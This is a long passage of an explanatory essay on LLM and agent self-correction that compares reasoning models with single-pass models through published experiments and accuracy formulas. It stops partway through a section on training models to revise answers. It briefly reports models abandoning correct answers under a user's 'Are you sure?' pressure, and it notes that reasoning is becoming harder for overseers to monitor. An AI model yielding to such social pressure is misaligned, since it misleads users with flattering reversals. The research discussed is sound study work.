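# Can LLM agents reliably correct themselves? Reasoning models compared with single-pass models

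## What self-correction means, and how reasoning models differ from single-pass models

Self-correction means that a language model replaces its own wrong step, answer or assumption with a right one. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and many now also work as agents. Software lets an agent open files, run programs or click through websites, and the model chooses each action after reading the result of the last. Most developers also train their newer models to write out long reasoning before answering. Researchers disagree about whether that training makes a model better at catching its own mistakes, and about how well results on exam-style questions carry over to agents.

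Suppose a user asks a coding agent to raise the time limit on a program's network requests from 30 seconds to 60. The project contains two settings files, one in the folder the program reads and one in a folder left over from an older version. The agent opens the leftover file, assumes it is the live one, and takes ten steps based on that assumption. It changes the number, edits the manual to match, writes a test that reads the same leftover file, sees the test pass, and reports that the job is done. Each step is competent on its own, but the program still gives up on requests after 30 seconds.

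Correcting this error requires detection (noticing that something is wrong), localisation (finding where it went wrong) and repair (fixing it). An agent can succeed at one step and fail at the next. It might run the program, see a request fail at 30 seconds and wrongly blame a stale cache, detecting the error but not locating it. Or it might realise that it opened the wrong file and edit the right one, but leave behind a test that still reads the leftover copy. This partial repair is arguably a troublesome one, because the test will keep passing whatever happens to the real setting.

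The agent could come to doubt the folder in two ways. It could reread its own steps and realise that it never checked which file the program loads. This is intrinsic self-correction, because the agent has received no new information. Or it could run the program and see the request time out. This is outside feedback, which means information about the error from beyond the model, whether from a test, a tool, a person or another model. It is still outside feedback if the agent itself decided to run the program. Agents receive something from outside at almost every step, so purely intrinsic correction is hard to isolate in their work. However, much of what they receive has no bearing on the error. For example, a message confirming that the leftover file saved correctly is new information, but it doesn't help the agent discover that the file is the wrong one.

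The literature uses the term more loosely than this. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of papers up to May 2024, defines self-correction as any method that uses language models to refine a model's response while the model is in use, with or without outside tools. It divides the process into an initial response, feedback on it (detection and localisation), and a refined response (repair). It also distinguishes correction of a finished answer from correction during generation, where feedback arrives on intermediate steps. It excludes methods that sample many answers and take the most common one, because they don't revise any of the answers.

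The survey traces much of the early optimism to a hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. This is often true of people, who can hear a wrong note in a piece they can't play, but it is less obvious for a language model, which has to recognise the mistake using the same knowledge that produced it.

### Why an early mistake persists

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, and one token is then drawn from that distribution. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole output is

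$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Once the model has written a token, that token is part of the input for every later one, and the model cannot delete it. If line two contains a wrong intermediate result, the model builds line three on it. Text that continues smoothly from a mistake is usually more probable than text that breaks off to contradict it, because most documents don't contain retractions partway through.

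If a model must answer 17 × 24 with only the number, and we assume for simplicity that it writes one digit at a time, it can't reach 408 once it has written "41". It had to do all the arithmetic inside the network before it wrote the second digit. A model that can write freely can write 418, multiply again by a different method, get 408, and give that as its answer. The wrong number stays in its input throughout, so a language model corrects itself by adding text that overrules the earlier text and then giving the new text more weight.

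A model that deliberates in writing can try an approach, test it on a simple case and drop it before it commits to an answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, describes answering without this deliberation as "no scratch work, no checking, no changing approach halfway through". Anthropic has a commercial interest in the feature, since it charges for it by the token, but its description of the mechanism is fair. The description establishes only that models have an opportunity to correct themselves. Experiments are needed to show whether they use it, and whether they use it on the steps that are actually wrong.

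### Three cases that often run together

A model can answer with no intermediate steps. It can also write out steps before answering, either because the prompt asks for them, typically with a phrase like "reason step by step", or because its developers trained it to. In both cases, the steps are called its chain of thought.

A single-pass model has no trained deliberation stage. It may answer directly or write out steps on request. Those steps tend to read like a worked solution in a textbook, with the model rarely going back to reconsider earlier ones. A reasoning model has had further training, usually by reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts at a problem and learns from those that score well. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the first results that gave the company confidence in this approach came in mid-2023.

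A reasoning trace is the recorded text of a reasoning model's deliberation. Traces are long and often untidy, and they contain reconsiderations, which are points where the model questions or changes its line of reasoning. The word "Wait" often marks them. A reconsideration does not necessarily correct anything. For example, a model can write "Wait, let me check that" and then repeat the same calculation with the same mistake.

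Treating the three cases as one leads to bad comparisons. If a reasoning model beats a model that answers directly, some of the gain may come from writing steps down, which any single-pass model can do when asked. It is fairer to compare the reasoning model with a single-pass model that is prompted to work step by step and, ideally, allowed to write about as much text. An experiment showing that a prompted model fails to find its own errors does not show what a trained model would do. The survey by Kamoi and colleagues covers papers from before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so its negative findings concern single-pass models.

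Limited access to the reasoning is also a practical obstacle. Anthropic never returns the raw chain of thought to developers, only a summary written by a different model, and OpenAI says in its guide to reasoning models that its interface does not show the reasoning tokens. Outside researchers who want to count how often a model reconsiders, or edit a trace to see what happens, mostly have to work with open models such as DeepSeek-R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3.

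### The agent loop

An agent is a language model in a loop. It receives a goal, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. The software that runs the loop is the harness: it builds the model's input, carries out the tool calls and manages retries. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, a study of errors in recorded agent runs, write the record after step $t$ as

$$\tau_{\le t} = (o_0, r_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, r_t, a_t, o_t),$$

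where each $a$ is an action, each $o$ is the observation that came back, and each $r$ is the model's recorded reasoning, if there is any. The agent draws its next action from a distribution that depends on the goal $g$ and this record, $a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$. The structure is the same as for tokens, one level up: a wrong action at step 1 is part of the input at step 10.

Agent tasks differ from question answering in two ways that affect self-correction. The model receives observations from the environment, which it did not write and which may contradict it, and this should help it correct itself. But its actions also change the environment, which makes mistakes harder to correct. A wrong line in a proof does no harm once the model has rejected it, but a wrong file edit or a mistakenly sent email can still do harm after the model recognizes the mistake.

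Duan and colleagues define an error as an incorrect state of the system that may lead to failure. Their examples include misread requirements, wrong tool calls, unsupported assumptions and repeated actions that stall progress. Self-recovery means that the agent resolves such an error through its own later reasoning and actions, without added help. The term covers only the local error, so an agent can recover from an error and still fail the task. In one run they describe, an agent looking up a flight mistakenly selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, and typed "SEA" there at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5, two steps after the error, and took three more steps to return to the airline's site and resume the search.

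Agents sometimes recover from an error without visibly detecting it. The same study describes an agent that has enough information to choose between two products but keeps switching between their pages. Eventually it picks the right one and moves on, without ever remarking that it had been repeating itself. Self-recovery therefore includes more than noticing a mistake and fixing it, and a high recovery rate would not by itself prove that agents understand what they got wrong.

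The model also does not always read the full record. Harnesses and the companies' own interfaces may drop reasoning from earlier turns, where a turn is everything from a user's message to the model's completed response, including tool calls. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 omit this reasoning by default, while the GPT-5.6 models keep it. Anthropic keeps it for recent models but removes it for older Opus and Sonnet models and for the small Haiku models up to version 4.5.

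Within a turn, the developer's code often has to pass the model's reasoning back to it. In the weather-tool example in OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, the code must add the reasoning to the context along with the tool's result. Changes unrelated to the task can also remove reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a harness that edits an earlier message can trigger an error or cause the interface to discard the thinking that followed the edit, depending on a setting. Switching to a model that cannot read the earlier thinking blocks discards them for that request without an error.

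In the settings file example, the agent might have noted in its deliberation at step 1 that there were two such files and that this one looked more likely. Without that deliberation, the record shows only that the agent opened a file and edited it. Losing the agent's doubt from the record makes the error harder to localise, but how much such losses increase the number of later errors has to be measured.

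### How the line has blurred

Reasoning models and single-pass models used to be separate products. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide from the time of the o3 and o4-mini models, divides the company's models into reasoning models and GPT models and tells developers when to use each. Most current models instead have an adjustable reasoning effort. OpenAI's settings run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though not every model accepts every setting. Developers can no longer turn reasoning off in some top-end models. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none", and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 reject requests to disable thinking.

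A high effort setting does not guarantee deliberation either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a testing tool called Inspect. AISI's *Reasoning*, part of the tool's manual, warns that the GPT-5.6 models use the effort setting as an upper limit and may produce no reasoning tokens on a prompt they classify as easy. This matters for self-correction because a false assumption is most dangerous when the task looks easy. The agent that opened the wrong settings file had a seemingly very simple job.

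Switching thinking on and off in the same model is an imperfect way to compare reasoning with single-pass answering, because some deliberation remains when thinking is off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in both modes and compared it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size with no thinking mode. The tests used two sets of competition mathematics problems (MATH500 and the harder AIME24) and one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The study measured accuracy and response length, and counted reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" across all the responses.

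| Test and measure | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500: accuracy | 92.8% | 82.9% | 59.9% |
| MATH500: average tokens | 4,384 | 958 | 703 |
| MATH500: reflection words | 83,703 | 646 | 0 |
| AIME24: accuracy | 63.3% | 24.0% | 6.7% |
| AIME24: average tokens | 11,395 | 4,062 | 1,729 |
| AIME24: reflection words | 12,184 | 184 | 0 |
| GPQA: accuracy | 59.1% | 47.9% | 30.2% |
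| GPQA: average tokens | 7,451 | 1,365 | 775 |
| GPQA: reflection words | 66,152 | 616 | 0 |

Switching thinking off cuts the reflection words on MATH500 by more than 99%, but some remain. In these cases the model leaves its thinking block empty and then reconsiders in the visible answer. Wang and colleagues also had another language model judge the off-mode outputs of three Qwen3 models, and it found reasoning in 92 to 100% of them. But the sample problem they print asks the model to "reason step by step", and a single-pass model given that prompt would write reasoning too. The remaining reflection words are better evidence that trained habits carry over into the off mode, because the older model produced none.

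The accuracy gap between Qwen3-8B with thinking off and the older model is also hard to interpret, because the two differ in much more than a thinking mode. In a second experiment, the team therefore trained three models from the same base, Qwen2.5-7B, on 80,000 examples each: one on deliberations only, one on direct solutions only, and one on a mixture of the two. On MATH500, the model trained only on direct solutions scored 53.1%, with an average of 430 tokens and no reflection words. The mixed model with thinking off scored 77.4%, with an average of 2,971 tokens and 64,622 reflection words in total, so it still did most of what it did with thinking on. Oddly, this behavior almost disappeared on AIME24, where the mixed model with thinking off used one reflection word and scored 5%, against 2.3% for the model trained on direct solutions.

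This leakage depends on the training recipe. Wang and colleagues cut the number of reflection words in off-mode output on MATH500 from 5,917 to 522 by using more direct examples, drawing the two kinds of example from different questions, and teaching the model to deliberate before teaching it to switch modes. Still, a study that uses a model's off mode as its single-pass baseline will probably understate what reasoning training adds, because some of the training's effects remain in the baseline.

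The absence of written reasoning is also becoming a weaker sign that a model hasn't reasoned. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining and some architectural changes.

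### What "reliably" could mean

The weakest sense is that review improves results on average. Two rates decide whether it does. The error correction rate, $c$, is the share of wrong answers that a review makes right, and the error introduction rate, $i$, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a model is right a fraction $a$ of the time before the review, its accuracy afterwards is

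$$a(1 - i) + (1 - a)c,$$

and the review helps only if $c/i$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. Take a model that starts at 80%, mends 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. It gains six points, loses eight, and ends at 78%. At 80% the correction rate has to be more than four times the introduction rate, and at 95% more than nineteen times. The better the model, the fewer errors there are to mend and the more right answers there are to spoil, so a habit of second-guessing that helps a weak model can hurt a strong one.

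A stricter sense is that review rarely makes things worse, which requires a low $i$ regardless of the average change. Someone who lets a model revise a working program overnight may care about this more than the net gain. A model can meet this standard by never changing anything, so $i$ means little without the correction rate.

In the strictest sense, self-correction means that the model recovers from nearly every serious error. Agents on long tasks come closest to needing this, because one uncorrected error can make the whole task fail. If an agent makes ten serious errors during a task and has a 90% chance of recovering from each, independently of the others, it recovers from all ten about 35% of the time. With a 99% chance, it does so about 90% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they illustrate how a model could look excellent on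 single questions and still be a poor choice for a week of unsupervised work.

There are three competing views on how far current models meet any of these standards. The first is that a model can seldom correct a finished answer without outside feedback that gives it new information. The second is that training for reasoning teaches models to find and fix their own errors as they reason. The third is that the reconsideration a model writes out mostly doesn't affect its answer, which is largely settled before the model writes "Wait".

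## The case that models cannot correct finished answers without outside feedback

A model reviews its answer using the same knowledge that produced it, so a fact it got wrong the first time will probably look right on review. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer to begin with.

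The argument alone doesn't rule out self-correction, because a second pass gives the model more room to calculate and some answers are easier to check than to find. But when Huang and colleagues ran the experiment, the model's reviews mostly made its answers worse.

### Why the early gains disappeared

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested self-correction on three sets of questions where earlier studies had reported large gains from it. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then answered again with the feedback in view, for at most two rounds of review. All the models were single-pass models from 2023. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, and the others answered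 samples of 200 questions (100 for HotpotQA).

The earlier studies compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as the two matched. Huang and colleagues first repeated that procedure, then removed the comparison and let the model decide whether to keep its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | Up to two reviews, stopping once correct | One review, no such stop | Two reviews, no such stop |
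|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Scores rose only when the correct answer was used to decide when to stop, and in that case every score rose. Under this stopping rule, the model never reviews a right answer, so it cannot change it to a wrong one, and any error it fixes raises the score. Having to continue also signals to the model that its current answer is wrong.

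That information helps a lot on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and GPT-3.5 first got 24.2% of them wrong. A program that guessed at random among the untried options would fix a quarter of those errors in the first round and a third of the rest in the second. That would fix half the errors in total, a gain of 12.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5 gained 13.9 points, so most of the apparent self-correction on this test could have come from guessing again.

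The wording of the review prompt also mattered, but changing it didn't make the method work. Of three prompts tested on GPT-4-Turbo, the least harmful was "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." After two rounds with it, the model's accuracy was half a point lower on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a difference of one question out of 200 on each. Under all three prompts, the accuracy of Llama-2, a weaker open model, fell sharply on GSM8K, from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%.

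### Finding the error and repairing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in four of the five kinds and agreed almost perfectly, so the mistakes were not subtle. GPT-4, the best of five models at the same task, identified the right step, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time. Having the models reason about each step before judging it made them flag more mistakes in solutions that contained none.

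For the repair test, the researchers told PaLM 2 where the first mistake in its own solution was. The model kept the steps before the mistake, generated new versions of the wrong step until one differed from the original (with up to eight tries), and continued from there. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, so even when the model was given the location, more than half of its wrong answers stayed wrong on every puzzle. Restarting from a random step fixed between 5% and 22%, so some of the benefit came from trying again. The paper's title arguably slightly overstates how well the model repairs mistakes, but locating them was clearly a bottleneck.

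Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that models locate errors more reliably when a prompt makes them write their reasoning as separate, self-contained steps.

Detection may be of little use, however, if the model lacks the knowledge to make the repair. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits the error correction rate $c$ into the chance that a checker flags a wrong claim, $r_d$, and the chance that the model then gets it right, $r_p$. It splits the error introduction rate $i$ into the chance of a false alarm, $\phi$, and the chance that the resulting rewrite breaks a right claim, $\rho$:

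$$c = r_d\, r_p, \qquad i = \phi\, \rho.$$

If the checker supplies a reference value, $r_p$ can be high. If it just flags the claim, the model has to try again using only what it learned in training, and its chance of success is close to zero for an obscure compound it never learned about. Suppose the model flags 80% of its wrong claims and repairs 2% of those. It then corrects 1.6% of its wrong claims, and perfect detection would raise that only to 2%.

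I think of this as the view's best argument for some errors and a weak one for others.

The argument that models need outside feedback to correct finished answers applies fully to facts the model never learned. It is weaker for arithmetic slips, because the model can multiply and may well get the right answer on a second try.

Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their survey, finding no major study up to May 2024 in which a prompted model reliably improved its own best first answers on general tasks. Many apparent successes had used the correct answer during the process or started from a poor first prompt. Huang and colleagues showed the effect of a poor first prompt on a task that involved writing text to meet set requirements. With the original study's prompts, having the model review its answer raised the score from 44% to 67%. When they put the full requirements into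 the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before review and 75.1% after.

Self-correction can also look more effective than it is when it uses more responses than the method it is compared with. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated GSM8K problems over two rounds, using nine responses in all, scored 83.0%. Choosing the most common of nine independent answers gave a score of 88.2%.

The survey describes three conditions under which correction does work:

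- The task makes checking much easier than answering. A model can check a list of politicians born in New York one name at a time, and it can easily verify that a sum comes to 24.
- Reliable outside information is available, such as the result of running a program.
- The developers have trained the model on a large set of corrections, which in most of the supervised studies meant tens or hundreds of thousands of examples.

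Kamoi and colleagues also argue that sceptics should base negative results on strong review prompts. Huang and colleagues used short, generic prompts, which are only a modest test of what a good review could do.

### When a review pays

A review raises accuracy only if $c/i > a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy before the review.

Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and a review fixes 20% of the wrong ones and spoils 3% of the right ones. It corrects 2 answers and spoils 2.7, so accuracy falls to 89.3%. The review fixes wrong answers at nearly seven times the rate at which it spoils right ones, but there are nine times as many right answers to spoil.

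Rearranging the rule shows that a review helps only while $a$ is below $c/(c+i)$, which is about 87% for this review. The same backtracking method can therefore help one model and harm another. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, on their object-tracking puzzle, it would raise one model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower another's from 99% to 92.8%. The losses occur because some solutions reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and rewriting that step can change the answer.

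Repeating the review doesn't get around the ceiling. If the two rates stay the same in every round, accuracy after $t$ rounds is

$$a_t = a^* - (1-c-i)^t\,(a^* - a_0), \qquad a^* = \frac{c}{c+i}.$$

Yang, Zhang and colleagues derive a formula of this form in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. In the example, further rounds lower the model's accuracy from 90% towards 87%. The formula assumes constant rates, but errors that survive one review are probably harder to fix in the next.

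Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, applies the same accounting to the GPT-4 result on GSM8K, where one review took the model from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the review fixed between zero and nine answers and spoiled between eight and seventeen. These ranges can't be narrowed from the published totals, so GPT-4 might have fixed none of its errors, or it might have fixed all of them and still scored lower.

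The rule also explains what happens when a user asks "Are you sure?" *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested such challenges on ten models and seven classification tasks, in 67,640 conversations. The challenge came whether or not the first answer was right, so it gave the model no information about the error. On average, models changed their answers 46% of the time and accuracy fell by 17 points.

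Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so the models had some ability to detect errors, but it was far too weak to raise accuracy. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about three. Because its starting accuracy was 88.4%, it needed a ratio of nearly eight to avoid losing accuracy, even if every change to a wrong answer had produced the right one.

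Social pressure accounts for part of the drop in scores. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, and adding "I don't think so" before the question increased the drop to 22.9 points. These models are old, and their exact rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the experiment gives reason not to treat a changed answer as evidence of reflection.

### How newer models fare

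Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, measured how often models corrected wrong answers and how often they introduced errors into right ones, using two sets of maths problems and a set of multi-step reasoning questions. Reviewing its answers raised the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini by 3.4 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points, o4-mini broke even, and GPT-5 and several other models lost accuracy. Models with an error introduction rate below about 0.5% held steady or improved, while those above it got worse.

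Some models can now improve their finished answers without outside feedback, even on ordinary maths and reasoning questions. But the gains are small, and GPT-5's loss suggests that newer reasoning models won't necessarily improve their answers.

Liu and Meng also tried a prompt that puts verification first. It cut GPT-4o-mini's error introduction rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A 2% rate can account for a loss of at most two points in a single round, so the original loss must have built up over repeated rounds. The prompt stopped the model from changing right answers to wrong ones but did not make it much better at fixing mistakes. Liu and Meng suggest that raising the correction rate probably requires training.

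Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report much larger gains on tasks they chose because review seemed likely to help. In one of them, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding the values is hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Another, BBEH, is a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. The study's counts of changed answers yield these rates:

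| Model | Formulas: first accuracy | Formulas: $c$ | Formulas: $i$ | BBEH, open-ended: first accuracy | BBEH: $c$ | BBEH: $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 50% | 6.1% | 17.0% | 15% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 58% | 0.7% | 38.2% | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 28.8% | 14% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | 35.3% | 22% | 6.8% |
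| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 80.9% | 9.4% | 0.5% |

On the formulas, the models fixed at least half of their errors and rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one, as the survey's first condition would predict. On BBEH, three of the five models changed about a quarter of their right answers to wrong ones, but their accuracy still rose because they had started with so few right answers.

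On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, DeepSeek V3.1 changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed 17% of its wrong answers, yet its score rose from 13.5% to 20%. These changes look more like new guesses than corrections.

Within BBEH, the gains were larger on subtasks that two language-model judges rated as easier to check (correlation 0.65). When a model has no way to check an answer, it can end up revising it without good reason. In the word-association game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

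Two problems make the reported gains less convincing. At least one of the first prompts asks for only a short answer, so the review may have given the model its first real chance to reason. The study also doesn't compare review with several fresh attempts that take the same total effort.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents CorrectBench, a benchmark covering eleven correction methods and seven sets of questions. Its results are favourable on average but uneven. The average gain was 12.7 points on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, while accuracy on GSM8K fell by 1.4 points. In one method, the model checks its answer by asking itself verification questions. Using this method on GPQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 31.6% of its errors and spoiled 8.1% of its right answers. Its initial accuracy was 32.3%, so these rates imply a gain of about 19 points. On the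 algebra set AQUA and on HotpotQA, its initial accuracy was above 80%, and the same calculation gives a gain of about 0.2 points on each.

The GPQA scores are suspicious. The test normally offers four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but the average first score across the models was 18.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 7.5%. Something other than poor reasoning, perhaps the answer format, probably lowered the first scores, and a second attempt may have fixed the problem.

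Tie and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models gain little from added review. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model because its training used the outputs of one, although it doesn't reason at length before answering. QwQ-32B, which does, improved considerably with added review on most of the tests. Their benchmark is therefore weak evidence on whether reasoning models benefit from review.

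Recent models also have trouble recognising a right answer among their own attempts. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models try 86 competition maths problems eight times each and then choose one of their answers. GPT-5.4-mini produced a right answer at least once on 54.7% of the problems but chose a right one on only 41.9%. A stronger model from another company raised the rate of right choices by 3.5 points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points.

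Outside feedback therefore helps only if it is better than the model's own judgement. Reitich gave each of two small models the other's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. Mistral's solutions cut Llama 3.2's accuracy from 83.8% to 67.4%, while Llama's solutions raised Mistral's from 34.6% to 85.2%.

### Do weaker models correct more of their errors?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports an "accuracy-correction paradox," in which a more accurate model fixed a smaller share of its errors than two weaker ones. On 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, DeepSeek's chat model scored 94% and fixed 16.7% of its errors when asked to check its work. GPT-3.5 scored 66.4% and fixed 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku scored 70.4% and fixed 29.1%. If this pattern were general, self-correction would be less likely to help better models, because they would need to fix a larger share of their errors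 to break even but would fix a smaller share.

The models may have been correcting different errors, since a strong model already gets the easy problems right and its remaining errors are on harder ones. Li similarly argues that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem. The results of repeated reviews fit this explanation. Over three rounds, GPT-3.5 fixed 67.9% of its errors and Claude fixed 60.8%, but DeepSeek fixed 20% in the first round and no more after that. If DeepSeek had kept fixing 20% of its remaining errors each round, it would have reached 49%.

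The evidence for the paradox is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed five of them, and the 95% confidence intervals for the three models overlap widely. The models themselves labeled the errors as deep or shallow. Calculation errors reportedly made up 22% of DeepSeek's errors, but no whole number out of 30 rounds to 22%, so the labels probably cover only some of the errors. Li's correction test also leaves out right answers, so it can't show whether a review would have improved overall accuracy.

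The rates from Stav and colleagues' study don't show a consistent paradox either. On the logical formulas, the stronger models generally fixed a larger share of their errors. On the open-ended BBEH tasks, the strongest model had the lowest correction rate, but the other four followed no such order. The task seems to matter more than the model's general strength. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repairing their own programs, also found that whether a repair succeeded depended overwhelmingly on the task. A fair test of the paradox would give every model the same wrong answers to correct.

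### A finished answer is a special case

All of these experiments start after the model has answered, which is the largest gap in this argument. A reasoning model may have made and fixed several mistakes by then, and the experiments don't measure those corrections.

A reasoning model's first idea might be wrong on 40 of 100 problems. If it fixes 32 of these while deliberating, it gives 92 right answers. A review then fixes one of the eight remaining errors but makes one right answer wrong, for a net gain of zero. An experiment on finished answers would correctly show that the review was useless, but it wouldn't measure the 80% of errors the model had already corrected. A result of zero can mean that a model can't correct itself or that it has already done most of the correcting it can do, and before-and-after scores don't distinguish the two.

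The results apply most directly to agents when a harness asks the model to review its finished work and the model only rereads the record. In the settings-file example, the agent might notice on rereading that it never checked which file the program loads, but it might just as easily undo a correct edit elsewhere. Once the agent runs the program and sees a request time out at 30 seconds, it has information that these experiments deliberately excluded.

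## The case that training for reasoning teaches models to correct themselves

People who hold the second view mostly accept the results on finished answers. They attribute those results to training that never rewarded the models for recovering from a bad step, and argue that reasoning models have had practice at this. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" through reinforcement learning.

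*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) suggests that this might work because rewarding a model for completing the task trains it to abandon mistakes that text prediction alone would lead it to continue. The idea goes back at least to 2015, when Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy for "exposure bias", which arises because a model learns from other people's text but has to continue its own when someone uses it.

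### How a reward for the final answer can teach backtracking

To train a model by imitation, developers collect good solutions and make each token in them more probable, given the tokens before it. But people usually leave their false starts out of the solutions they write up, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeek-R1* that human-written solutions often omit explicit reflection and verification. Training on these solutions gives a model many examples of how to continue after a correct step, but almost none of what to write after a wrong one.

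Earlier chatbots did get some reinforcement learning, but the reward usually reflected which answers human raters preferred. Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards correct answers instead. In DeepSeek's version, each round of training works like this:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at the same question. It draws its tokens at random from its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A program scores each attempt by comparing the final answer with the known one or, for code, by running tests. A smaller rule rewards the right format. Nothing scores the reasoning.
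3. The program compares each score with the average for the group.
4. The update makes every token in an above-average attempt somewhat more probable, and every token in a below-average attempt somewhat less probable.

The size of the push on attempt $i$, called its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})},$$

where $r_i$ is its score. The full method also limits how far one update can move the model.

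Suppose that in eight of the 16 attempts, the model makes no mistakes and gets the right answer. In the other eight, it copies a number wrongly in line two. In six of those, it carries on and gets the wrong answer, while in two it stops to check, finds the error and gets the right answer. Each attempt scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so nobody has to label the error or the check. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The check that found the error appears only in right attempts, so it becomes more probable. The error appears in two right attempts and six wrong ones, so its average advantage is about −0.77 and it becomes less probable.

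The method is crude, however. If one of the clean attempts includes a pointless "Wait, let me check", that text gets the same +0.77 as the check that corrected an answer. This may be one reason why traces contain so many reconsiderations that change nothing. And if all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. So the model has to recover by luck occasionally before training can make recovery more common.

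### Rewarding a better second attempt

In September 2024, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, the first strong evidence that reinforcement learning could teach self-correction, in this case of finished answers. They had a model answer a problem, then told it that there might be an error and asked it to answer again, whether or not the first answer was right. Without the self-correction training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on the MATH competition problems fell from 52.6% on the first answer to 41.4% on the second.

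The researchers first tried to fix this with imitation. STaR trained the model on its own revisions that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Pair-SFT trained it on wrong answers paired with right answers to the same problem. Neither worked well, and the models often learned to leave their first answer almost unchanged. The model trained on pairs also got better at correcting the mistakes in its training data but worse at correcting its own, because training had changed which mistakes it made. When the researchers added pairs in which both answers were right, the model scored 55% on both attempts, and no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

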